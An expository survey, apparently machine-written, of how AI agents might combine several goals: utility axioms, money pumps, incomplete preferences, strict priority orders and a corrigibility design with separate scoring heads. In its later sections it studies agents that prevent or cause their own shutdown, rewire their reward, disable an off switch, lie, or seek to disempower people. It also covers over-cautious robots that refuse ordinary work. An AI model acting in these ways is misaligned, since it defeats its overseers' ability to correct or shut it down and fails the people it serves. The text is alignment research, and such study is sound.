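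All of these methods look for goals that keep their meaning across situations. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) instead lets the trade-off itself vary from one situation to the next. In one example, someone asks an assistant to share a document. Sending it completes the task, but a rule of conduct may require withholding it. An agent with fixed weights compares the urgency of the request with the sensitivity of the document. The learned alternative counts how often people have rewarded sending in each situation. If they have rewarded it k times out of n, the agent sends the document with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

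The measure of success comes from a model of selection in which all copies of an agent face the same situation, and only those that take the action people reward are copied. In this model, a population grows fastest in the long run if the share of copies taking each action matches how often people reward it. Regret is the growth that a population loses by departing from those shares. The test had 144 situations, and in 60 of them people never rewarded completing the task.

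| Policy | Regret per generation |
|---|---|
| Best fixed weights | 0.074 |
| Learned counts, after 20,000 generations | 0.005 |

The learned policy overtook the fixed weights after about 1,260 generations, or nine encounters with each situation. The difference was clearest where people never rewarded the task. At one level of sensitivity, the agent with fixed weights would send the document more than half the time once the request was urgent enough, while the learned policy sent it about 0.7% of the time, regardless of urgency.

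This is weaker evidence for separate goals than it may seem. Brennan and colleagues point out that one score for each action would produce the same behaviour, so the learned policy's advantage does not come from keeping the goals separate. The learned policy also had 144 adjustable numbers while the fixed one had two, and two weights could not reproduce the sharp boundary in the test environment. The counts don't help in a new situation, where the basic learned policy sends the document half the time. Matching people's reward frequencies is best only when all copies of the agent share the same fate. If people reward an action 80% of the time, a single agent that always takes it succeeds 80% of the time, but one that matches the frequency succeeds only 68%.

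### When people cannot compare the options

Most preference data for training AI systems comes from people who have to pick one of two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forcing this choice can make a rational person look irrational to the system learning from it, and can lead a robot to stop consulting that person. The paper studies a game in which a robot learns a person's preferences and then considers a new plan. The robot can carry out the plan, keep the status quo, or defer to the person, who accepts or rejects the plan. The robot's payoff is whatever the result is worth to the person.

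Suppose that a person cares about both deliveries and care and finds plans A and B incomparable. If forced to choose, the person settles on some weight for that occasion, which varies around a typical value t with a small standard deviation τ. If d₁ and d₂ are again the first option's leads on the two goals, the probability of choosing it is approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

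where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, plan A's average lead over plan B is 1 point and the noise is also 1 point. The person chooses plan A about 84% of the time and plan B the other 16%. Between (8, 8) and plan B there is no noise at all, because the weight makes no difference. The person is entirely consistent except where the goals conflict.

A robot that assumes a person has a single utility function infers that they value plan A at 5 and plan B at 4 but choose B by mistake 16% of the time. If the robot treats those values as certain, carrying out plan A is worth 5 and deferring to the person is worth only 0.84 × 5 + 0.16 × 4 = 4.84, so it carries out plan A without asking.

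Whether a robot should defer to a person depends on how certain it is about what the person wants. If it is unsure, the benefit of using the person's knowledge may outweigh the person's apparent errors. In 1,000 simulations with a single noisy utility, a learner that made only a best guess at the utility never deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to represent its uncertainty, and that people should be allowed to answer that two options are incomparable.

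The robot can learn two utilities from such answers and compare its actions by dominance. The researchers prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated. But an action that nothing dominates need not be the best one, and if acting, waiting and deferring are all incomparable, the robot has no basis for choosing. The repair also does not help when the person makes errors and the robot is certain of the utilities, because deferring is then always dominated.

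### Impossibility theorems in ethics

Some incomparability might disappear if people thought harder or answered more questions. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that some of it will remain, because people hold ethical principles that no complete ranking can satisfy. His main examples come from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of wellbeing.

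One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that many people find plausible. They lead round in a circle:

1. Start with a population of equally and extremely happy people. Make them slightly happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This does not make things worse.
2. Share the wellbeing equally, at a level just above that of the added people. If there are enough of them, this does not make things worse either.
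3. Make everyone slightly better off, but still with lives barely worth living. This is an improvement.
4. Some extremely happy population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If step 1 began with that population, it is at least as good as the result of step 3.

The starting population is therefore both worse than the final one and at least as good as it. Any agent that ranks all outcomes has to violate at least one of the principles. Learning the ranking from people does not avoid the problem, because their answers to a series of comparisons can be circular in the same way.

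An exchange rate between the competing goals does not solve this either, because the problem of units comes up again. Suppose an agent adds average wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 10, to total wellbeing divided by ten billion. With ten billion people, the two terms are equal. With ten trillion people, the total counts for a thousand times as much as the average, so the average has practically no influence on the choice. Eckersley makes this point about all linear exchange rates, and argues that more complicated formulas have versions of the same problem.

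He proposes building the uncertainty into the agent's objective. One way is to use a partial order, which lets the agent leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that the agent must leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. Another way is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step of the circle, so the probabilities of breaking the individual steps must add up to at least 1. In a circle of four steps, at least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. An agent could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

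The biggest difficulty, as Eckersley acknowledges, is what the agent should do when it cannot rank its options. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, but he considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing is also a choice, and may violate one of the principles. Probabilities over rankings give the agent more information, but they do not measure how bad each mistake would be. The agent cannot distinguish a 30% chance of a catastrophe from a 30% chance of a slight loss without the common scale that the proposal was meant to avoid.

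One can also accept the theorems and reject one of the principles. Some philosophers argue that a vast population with lives barely worth living really could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one such answer into powerful systems while people disagree so much. This is a reason for caution about contested questions, but it does not show that competing goals can never be ranked. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, though the theorems he works through concern wellbeing.

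Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. The second claim is more doubtful, because control over other people could be useful under every ranking that an agent considers possible.

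## Whether a rational agent must have a single utility

A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern seems to remove the designers' choice about how an agent combines its goals, because it derives a single utility from four modest conditions on the agent's preferences. These conditions, or axioms, concern lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The office robot's coin toss between plans A and C is an example.

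- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as the rest of the lottery is identical.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

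In Bowling and colleagues' example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip with the same odds that yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

The theorem states that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

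The theorem lets u combine any number of separate scores for an outcome, by any formula. A robot that rates each day by its lowest score, and maximises the average rating, satisfies all four axioms. So does a robot that deducts 1,000 points for any day on which care falls below 3. This penalty makes u jump, but the continuity axiom concerns probabilities and allows such jumps. Any fixed, complete and continuous rule that respects independence is equivalent to maximising one utility over outcomes, however many goals it combines.

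Many "multi-goal" designs are therefore single-utility agents with structured inputs. The structure affects which plan the agent chooses, but anything true of utility maximisers in general is also true of these designs.

### What happens when an axiom fails

A design falls outside the single-utility class only if it breaks an axiom. The worst-score rule breaks independence if the robot averages its scores over days before applying the rule. The robot is then indifferent between plans A and C, so independence requires it to be indifferent between plan C and a coin toss between the two plans. But the rule ranks the coin toss above both plans.

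Bowling and colleagues prove with a small example, which also applies to the robot, that a floor on an average violates two axioms. With a floor of 3 on average care, the robot prefers plan B (4, 4) to plan A (10, 0), because A misses the floor. If each plan is mixed half and half with plan C, the mixture with A averages (5, 5) and the mixture with B averages (2, 7). Both mixtures meet the floor, so the robot now prefers the one with A because it delivers more, and this reversal violates independence.

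Continuity fails too. The robot prefers the earlier mixture of 70% plan A and 30% plan C, at (7, 3), to plan B. If it adds even a tiny chance of using plan A instead of this mixture, care drops below 3 and the robot prefers plan B. No mixture is exactly as good as plan B.

| Combination rule | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None |
| Lowest score of each day, then averaged | None |
| Lowest of the average scores | Independence |
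| Floor on one average, then maximise another | Independence and continuity |
| Strict priority order | Continuity |
| Dominance and nothing else | Completeness and continuity |

In the 1950s Melvin Hausner showed that if an agent drops the continuity axiom but keeps the other three, it has a list of utilities in order of rank. It compares two lotteries on the first utility and looks at the next one only if they tie. Under these three axioms, this strict priority order is the only alternative to a single utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the result.

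An infinitely bad outcome produces such a list. Suppose the owners regard a crushed foot as worse than any number of missed parcels. The robot prefers a risk-free plan that scores (8, 8) to plan B, but it prefers plan B if the (8, 8) plan carries any chance of crushing a foot, even one in a trillion. No level of risk makes the two plans equally good. Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough if there is one such level of disaster and continuity holds among the safe outcomes. The first entry measures the chance of staying safe and the second measures everything else.

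### One utility without a reward for each step

Skalse and Abate proved that most combination rules have no equivalent Markovian reward, but this does not contradict the argument above. The worst-score and floor rules they studied rank averages and so break an axiom, which leaves no single utility to turn into a reward. Even an agent that does have a single utility may have no reward for each step, and Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition needed for one to exist.

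Under the four axioms, a designer can always reward the agent at each step with the change in the utility of its history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, each reward may depend on everything that came before. For example, for the robot that rates a day by the lower of its two totals, an afternoon that scores (0, 4) is worth 4 points after a morning of (4, 0), because the totals come to (4, 4). The same afternoon is worth nothing after a morning of (0, 4), because the totals come to (0, 8).

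A Markovian reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in value between them must then change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. An agent satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

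where h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for the step. The robot's rule fails this test. Half-days of (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both worth 0, so the difference between them is 0. After a morning of (4, 0), the totals are (8, 0) and (4, 4), worth 0 and 4. No factor turns a difference of 0 into 4. The robot has one utility over days but no reward per step, unless its state includes the running totals.

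### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) because of the prestige, and for the same reason prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But C pays so much more than A that the academic prefers C to A. The dean swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

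An agent with several goals can produce such a cycle if it prefers whichever plan ranks higher on most of them. Suppose that the plans rank X, Y, Z on deliveries, Y, Z, X on care, and Z, X, Y on battery life. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two goals to one.

An academic who foresees the dean's offers can escape this version by accepting C and then refusing to trade further. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the academic keep contract A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the academic refuses again, C in exchange for A. Working backwards, the academic would accept C at the last stage, preferring it to A. At the second stage, refusing B would lead to C, so the academic would take B. At the first stage, the choice is therefore between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. The academic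 pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

### Options that an agent does not rank

An agent with separate goals is more likely to violate completeness than transitivity. A robot that goes by dominance alone has no preference between plan A and plan B, but it is not indifferent between them either. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes indifference from this lack of preference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them if it gains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of case a preferential gap.

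A gap also seems to make a money pump possible. Suppose the robot has plan A, at (10, 0), and someone offers plan B, at (4, 4), in exchange. The robot does not rank the two plans, so it may accept. Someone then offers to exchange plan B for a worse version of plan A, at (9, 0). The robot does not rank these two options either, so it may accept again and end up with (9, 0) when it could have kept (10, 0).

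The gap permits this loss but, unlike the academic's cycle, does not force it. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the robot refuses (9, 0) because it has given up (10, 0), and it keeps plan B. Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had refused, and an agent that foresaw this would not have taken that path.

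Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. In his view only the options still available should guide a choice, and a refused option is a sunk cost. Without a memory of refused options, the robot can still protect itself by caution, declining any first step that might lead to a loss and offers no prospect of a clear gain. Gustafsson turns this caution into a trap. The robot again has plan A, and it faces up to four choices:

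1. Accept (9, 0) and stop, or continue.
2. Accept (8, 0) and stop, or continue.
3. Accept (4, 4) and stop, or continue.
4. Choose between (10, 0) and (3, 4).

At the fourth stage the robot might choose either option. Continuing at the third stage therefore risks (3, 4), which is worse than (4, 4), and cannot lead to anything that dominates (4, 4), so the cautious robot would accept (4, 4). At the second stage it might then choose either (8, 0) or (4, 4). Continuing at the first stage therefore risks (8, 0), which is worse than (9, 0), and cannot lead to anything that dominates (9, 0). The robot accepts (9, 0) at once, although (10, 0) was available throughout.

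Thornley's policy also avoids this trap. A robot that has refused (9, 0) will not accept (8, 0), and one that has refused (4, 4) will not choose (3, 4), so either can safely continue. The disagreement is about whether an agent may consider options it has already refused. Gustafsson argues plausibly that an ideally rational person should ignore them. For a machine, the practical question is whether designers can build an agent that keeps a record of what it refused, and whether keeping the record makes the agent worse off. In these examples, the record prevents the loss without making the agent worse off.

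In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalises this approach, in which the agent compares whole plans rather than single trades. He derives conditions under which an agent that leaves some options unranked neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain.

### The pressure on capable agents

In AI safety, money pumps are used to argue that highly capable AI will behave as if it maximised one utility. According to this argument, an agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser can be exploited, and developers and competition will eliminate exploitable systems. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets the argument out carefully and rejects each of its premises.

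Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing is an agent that treats some outcome as infinitely bad and will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and the same to avoid a 1% or 0.001% risk. The agent gets something for its penny each time and never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. The money-pump argument therefore does not rule out a strict priority order. Bales is less sure than Thornley that the money pump for completeness fails, at least as a guide to how advanced systems will behave.

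Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every possible exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. A cycle does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. Someone who wants to cheat an AI system could equally well feed it false information, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Consistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets, and choosing as if by expected utility is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail.

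A system that designs its own successor has a further reason to hesitate before removing a cycle from its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though its designer prefers C to A.

Finally, Bales argues that the prediction has no content unless something restricts the utilities. An agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to swap the carrot for an apple seems to have cyclic preferences. But it could be maximising a utility that assigns value to having a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Because utilities can be defined this freely, a single one can combine any number of goals, but it can also describe any behaviour.

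Bales accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation pushes systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. This seems right, and some evidence points the same way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models are less often indifferent, have fewer cycles in their preferences, and make choices that a single utility function fits more accurately.

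*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that fitting a utility to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test, because coherent values should extend to new cases. The researchers built 100 ladders, each a series of graded versions of a statement, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If preferences are coherent, the share of comparisons a version wins should rise steadily from one rung to the next. The results led the researchers to question whether the models have coherent values at all. They also tentatively suggest that smaller models trained by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may be more coherent than the models they learned from, which would mean that coherence does not simply increase with size.

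### Committees, markets and contracts

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes systems that are hard to exploit but have no single utility. His example is a committee that chooses a pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they keep whichever of the two they already have. Nobody can lead them through a cycle of trades, but no utility over pizzas describes their choices, because those depend on which pizza they started with. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The robot that chooses by dominance is such a committee, with the goals of deliveries and care as its members.

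Financial markets are his larger example. Traders exchange goods when none of them loses by it. Two paths of trading can lead to the same prices but distribute wealth differently among the traders. The traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market as a whole has no preference between the distributions.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee have a reason to merge. In their example, John and David share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. They value the toppings as follows.

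| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Each could agree to give up his veto if the other did the same.

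The terms depend on how often each offer comes. Suppose that over some months John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings, and anchovy for pepperoni on 40 others. If both drop their vetoes completely, John gains 60 points in total and David gains nothing. If John still drops his completely but David drops his only half the time, chosen at random, they eat anchovy as often as before, with 20 fewer evenings of mushroom and 20 more of pepperoni, and each of them gains 20 points.

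Wentworth and Lorell argue that such bargains remain available as long as the committee prefers one option to another but ranks neither against some third option. When no such bargains remain, the committee has one consistent ranking and acts as a single utility maximiser. They conclude that a single agent with unranked options likewise has an incentive to rewrite itself.

This matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using unranked options to build agents that people can shut down. According to Benavoli and colleagues, he proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent with no preference between the two would have neither motive, unless it later formed a preference.

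Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a weakness in their argument. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow the anchovy, they could accept both changes as one plan, because both prefer the result. Petersen's agent does this, and it gets the gain without completing its preferences. The argument for merging is stronger if a designer or a training process fixes in advance the preferences of an agent that will not look ahead. The argument also assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely and can make a binding contract.

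If an agent looks ahead and can randomise, every undominated plan is optimal for some set of weights on its goals. Once the agent has chosen such a plan, an observer could therefore describe it as maximising a weighted sum. But the weights follow from the plan the agent chose, and another undominated plan would have implied different ones. Unless the agent commits to those weights, it can leave the same trade-off undecided the next time.

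Two participants in an online exchange disagreed about whether designers should want separate goals. The first claimed that a sensibly designed mind would not combine all its independent measures into a single objective function. The second replied that humans keep separate measures only because natural selection produced messy minds, and that someone building a mind from scratch could give it one utility function. The first answered that any formula for sharing scarce resources among billions of people would be mistaken from the start, so an intelligent machine would look for results that are good enough. The second countered that there may still be a best option once the machine has combined everyone's preferences, and that the machine should take it.

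The second participant is right that several goals do not by themselves rule out a best option, but takes the combined preferences as given. The first participant doubted that anyone could write those preferences down correctly. If they are written down incorrectly, the highest-ranked option may be a bad one, and a consistent machine will choose it more reliably.

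## Strict priority orders among goals

A strict priority order needs no exchange rates between goals, because a lower goal matters only when plans tie on every goal above it. If care ranks above deliveries, the office robot follows plan C (0, 10) and stays at its charger. It would prefer a plan that scored (1, 10), which adds some deliveries without reducing care, but it would reject one that scored (10, 9.9) because the care score is lower.

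Designers can build a strict priority order into how an agent chooses actions. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) learns separate forecasts of the norm violations and the reward that will follow from each action, and does not combine them when it chooses. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then narrows these down by a second norm-related score, and uses reward only to choose among the actions that remain.

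### Putting safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues base their two-entry utility, which puts avoiding a disaster before everything else, on an axiom called Safety First. If p and q are any two lotteries without a disaster, then

ε · disaster + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q, for every ε > 0.

This holds even if p is the best safe lottery available and q is the worst.

The resulting utility assigns (0, u(o)) to a safe outcome o and (−1, 0) to a disaster. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 8, so its expected utility is (−0.1, 7.2). It loses to a safe plan worth 1, at (0, 1), but beats a plan that has an 11% chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 100, at (−0.11, 89).

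To extend this to a series of events, the researchers assume that past events do not change the agent's preferences about the future. If an event e is neither a disaster nor the end of the series, and τ is whatever follows it, the utility of the whole is

( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ) )

where r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) is a discount factor. The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that no disaster follows. Reward that the agent collects now therefore counts only in proportion to its chance of staying safe afterwards, so it gains nothing by collecting reward on the way to a certain disaster.

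In the paper's example, an agent has four steps to move between neighbouring states. Some states are dangerous, and each time the agent leaves one, there is a 0.1 chance of an unsafe event. From one dangerous state, the agent goes left because that is safer, although the rewards on the right are higher. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. An agent that leaves two dangerous states stays safe with probability 0.81, compared with 0.9 for an agent that leaves only one.

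Shakerinava and colleagues also compare a priority order with two alternatives on a map where a robot must reach a target near an unsafe region. They measure risk by how much of the path lies inside the region. Under a priority order, the robot goes round the region. If the designer instead adds a risk penalty to the path length, the robot cuts through a corner. A limit on risk can produce either path, depending on where the designer sets it.

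Ordinary Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions always have a best policy that never randomises, does not change over time and is best from every starting state. The researchers prove that this remains true under a priority order. It can fail when an average must stay at or above a floor, because the best policy may then have to randomise or depend on where the agent starts. They trace the difference to the independence axiom, which a priority order satisfies and a floor does not.

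The proof assumes that the agent discounts every goal by a factor below 1. But in the Safety First utility, the factor on the first entry is exactly 1. A lower factor would make a disaster count for less the later it came. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover the case that motivates the paper. When the number of steps is fixed, as in the four-step example, the agent can still work backwards from the last step, though its best action may depend on how many steps remain.

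### When nothing ties

On the map, many paths have a risk of exactly zero, so the robot can choose among them by length. Estimated risks in a real building will almost never be equal. Suppose the office robot has two routes. The main corridor allows 10 deliveries a day with a daily accident risk of 0.1000, and the back corridor allows 1 delivery a day with a risk of 0.0999. A robot that puts safety first always takes the back corridor. Over 10,000 days, it avoids one accident on average and makes 90,000 fewer deliveries.

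The robot also has to determine which route is safer. If it estimates each risk from 10,000 trial runs, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.003, thirty times the true difference. It would then rank the routes correctly about 51% of the time. It would need about 70 million runs on each route to make the difference twice as large as its standard error. With fewer runs, the choice of route depends almost entirely on random error, and the deliveries, which are easy to count, have no influence.

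Benavoli and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that must never kill anyone. Driving a car always carries some chance of a fatal accident, so a robot that applies this rule literally will refuse to drive to get coffee. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that priority orders suit only goals that people would never trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon.

### Slack and its cost

The usual remedy is slack, a tolerance within which the agent treats options as tied. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns a separate value for each action on each goal. It keeps every action whose value on the first goal is within the slack of the best, then filters the remaining actions the same way on the second goal, and so on down the list. With a slack of 0.001 on accident risk, the two corridors tie and the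 robot takes the main one.

Choosing how much slack to allow is difficult. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method learns an exact priority order if the slack is smaller than the smallest real difference between the values of any two actions, but designers generally cannot know that difference in advance. Slack that small also protects only against errors in the estimates. Once the robot had learned the true risks, it would go back to giving up 90,000 deliveries to prevent one accident.

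Larger slack lets the robot ignore such differences, but small concessions can add up over many decisions. If the slack is τ and the discount factor is γ, the agent's eventual return on the top goal falls short of the best possible by at most

τ / (1 − γ).

With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1. If an accident lowers the score by one point, a loss of that size could raise the risk of an accident from 10% to about 20%, even though no single decision raises it by more than 0.1 percentage points.

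Slack can also make the robot inconsistent. Suppose it has three routes and again a slack of 0.001.

| Route | Accident risk | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0992 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.0984 | 1 |

The difference in risk between routes 1 and 2 is within the slack, so the robot treats them as tied and prefers route 1 because it allows more deliveries. It prefers route 2 to route 3 for the same reason. But the difference in risk between routes 1 and 3 is larger than the slack, so it prefers route 3 to route 1. These preferences form a cycle, which a money pump can exploit. A strict order without slack never produces such a cycle. If all three routes are open, the robot takes route 2, but if someone closes route 3, which it was not using, it switches to route 1.

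A designer can avoid such cycles by setting a fixed threshold for a goal, beyond which further improvement is ignored. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to explain how this differs from slack. Slack might allow arrival up to 20% later than the fastest possible time, while a threshold might require arrival within 30 minutes. To set a threshold, the designer needs some idea of what is achievable. If the safest route through a building carries a 10% risk, no route can meet a threshold of 1%, whereas slack would be measured from that 10%.

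Neither the slack version nor the threshold version is easy to learn. Tercan and Prabhu report that an earlier slack-based method is guaranteed to find the desired policy only if the slack is kept within a limit that is usually too tight to express what people want. The method can still work in practice when the slack exceeds that limit. With thresholds, the Bellman equation no longer holds, and existing learning methods can fail even on ordinary problems such as reaching a destination while also caring about the route.

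Some methods called "lexicographic" are closer to setting a minimum standard for one goal than to giving it strict priority. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers from recorded data, alternating between reducing safety costs and increasing reward. Although the paper describes safety as a non-negotiable priority, it defines the best policy as the one with the highest reward among those whose expected safety cost is within a fixed limit, so a policy already within the limit does not rank higher for being safer.

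### Nayebi's weighted priority order

Designers can also try to imitate a priority order by giving the top goal a very large weight. *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that designers then have to search for suitable weights by hand, with no guarantee that the agent will respect the higher goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) provides such a guarantee for a small game between an assistant and a person.

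An agent is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. Under Nayebi's five criteria, the agent must shut down when asked, must not prevent people from asking, must not cause its own shutdown, must ensure that any agents it creates behave the same way, and must otherwise pursue its task.

Nayebi first argues that a single stream of reward cannot meet all five. The proof concerns environments with three features:

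- The agent can switch itself off, after which it receives a reward of 0 forever.
- It can rewire its reward, so that every later reward is a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some states that people consider catastrophic give a positive reward.

An agent that expects a positive return from continuing will not switch itself off. If it can rewire its reward to a constant r, it can collect r/(1 − γ), which is more than it could earn honestly. If the only way to a valuable resource leads through a catastrophic state, the best policy goes through that state. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy the criteria in all such environments.

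The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. A designer could reward the agent for shutting down when asked, instead of fixing that reward at 0. An agent has a reason to rewire its rewards only if it values the altered rewards as much as the original ones.

Nayebi's alternative has five separately defined scores, or heads. In the one-round game, the assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. It can also send the person a message.

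| Head | How it scores the assistant | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 to 1 | 34 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 | 22 |
| Caution | A penalty for changing how well the assistant could achieve various other goals | −1 to 0 | 21 |
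| Task | How useful the result is | −B to B | 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum of these scores. The weights w₁ to w₅ must decrease from one head to the next and satisfy three further conditions:

- w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅
- w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅
- w₄ > (2B/|c_min|)·w₅

Here c_min is the mildest nonzero penalty the caution head can give. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.1, the right-hand sides are 33.5, 11.5 and 20, so the example weights just meet the conditions. The conditions ensure that good behaviour always earns more than bad behaviour, even if everything else goes as badly as possible with the good behaviour and as well as possible with the bad.

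| Comparison | Lowest total for the first | Highest total for the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, or not waiting | −10 | −11 | 1 |
| Telling the truth, or lying, while waiting | 34 | 13 | 21 |
| Least impact, or more, while waiting and truthful | 55 | 54.9 | 0.1 |

In the first row, an assistant scores 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10 if it waits but lies, gets the full caution penalty and does the task as badly as possible. It scores −34 + 22 + 1 = −11 if it does not wait but does everything else perfectly. An assistant that maximises the total therefore always waits. By the same reasoning, it tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible, and the task score affects its choice only after that.

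Real heads will contain errors, so Nayebi also bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has more impact than necessary:

P(failure) ≤ C·ε, where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

The three Δs are the margins in the last table. The total error ε is the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in the learned total. In the example, C = 1 + 1/21 + 10, or about 11, so a total error of 0.01 limits the failure probability to about 11%. This guarantee is weak, and it requires high accuracy. Even with perfect planning, keeping the total error to 0.01 means the learned total can be wrong by at most 0.0025, on a scale that runs from −101 to 57.

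Most of C comes from the caution margin of 0.1, and wider gaps between the weights would increase that margin. With weights of 80, 42, 41, 40 and 1, C falls to about 0.55 and the same total error gives a limit of about 0.6%. The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because the larger weights also roughly double the effect of errors in the heads.

### Separate heads and a single total

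The assistant in Nayebi's design maximises a weighted sum of bounded terms. This satisfies all four axioms of expected utility, so the assistant is a single-utility agent, although Nayebi and *The Oversight Game* (2025) both call the design a lexicographic utility framework. Designers define the goals separately and the assistant learns them separately, but it adds them together when it chooses.

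The weights do not produce a strict order outside the game. Completely losing the off switch lowers the score by 23 points, while telling a lie instead of the truth lowers it by 44. An assistant forced to choose between the two would therefore give up the switch, although switch access ranks higher. This conflict never arises in the one-round game, because an assistant that waits always keeps the switch.

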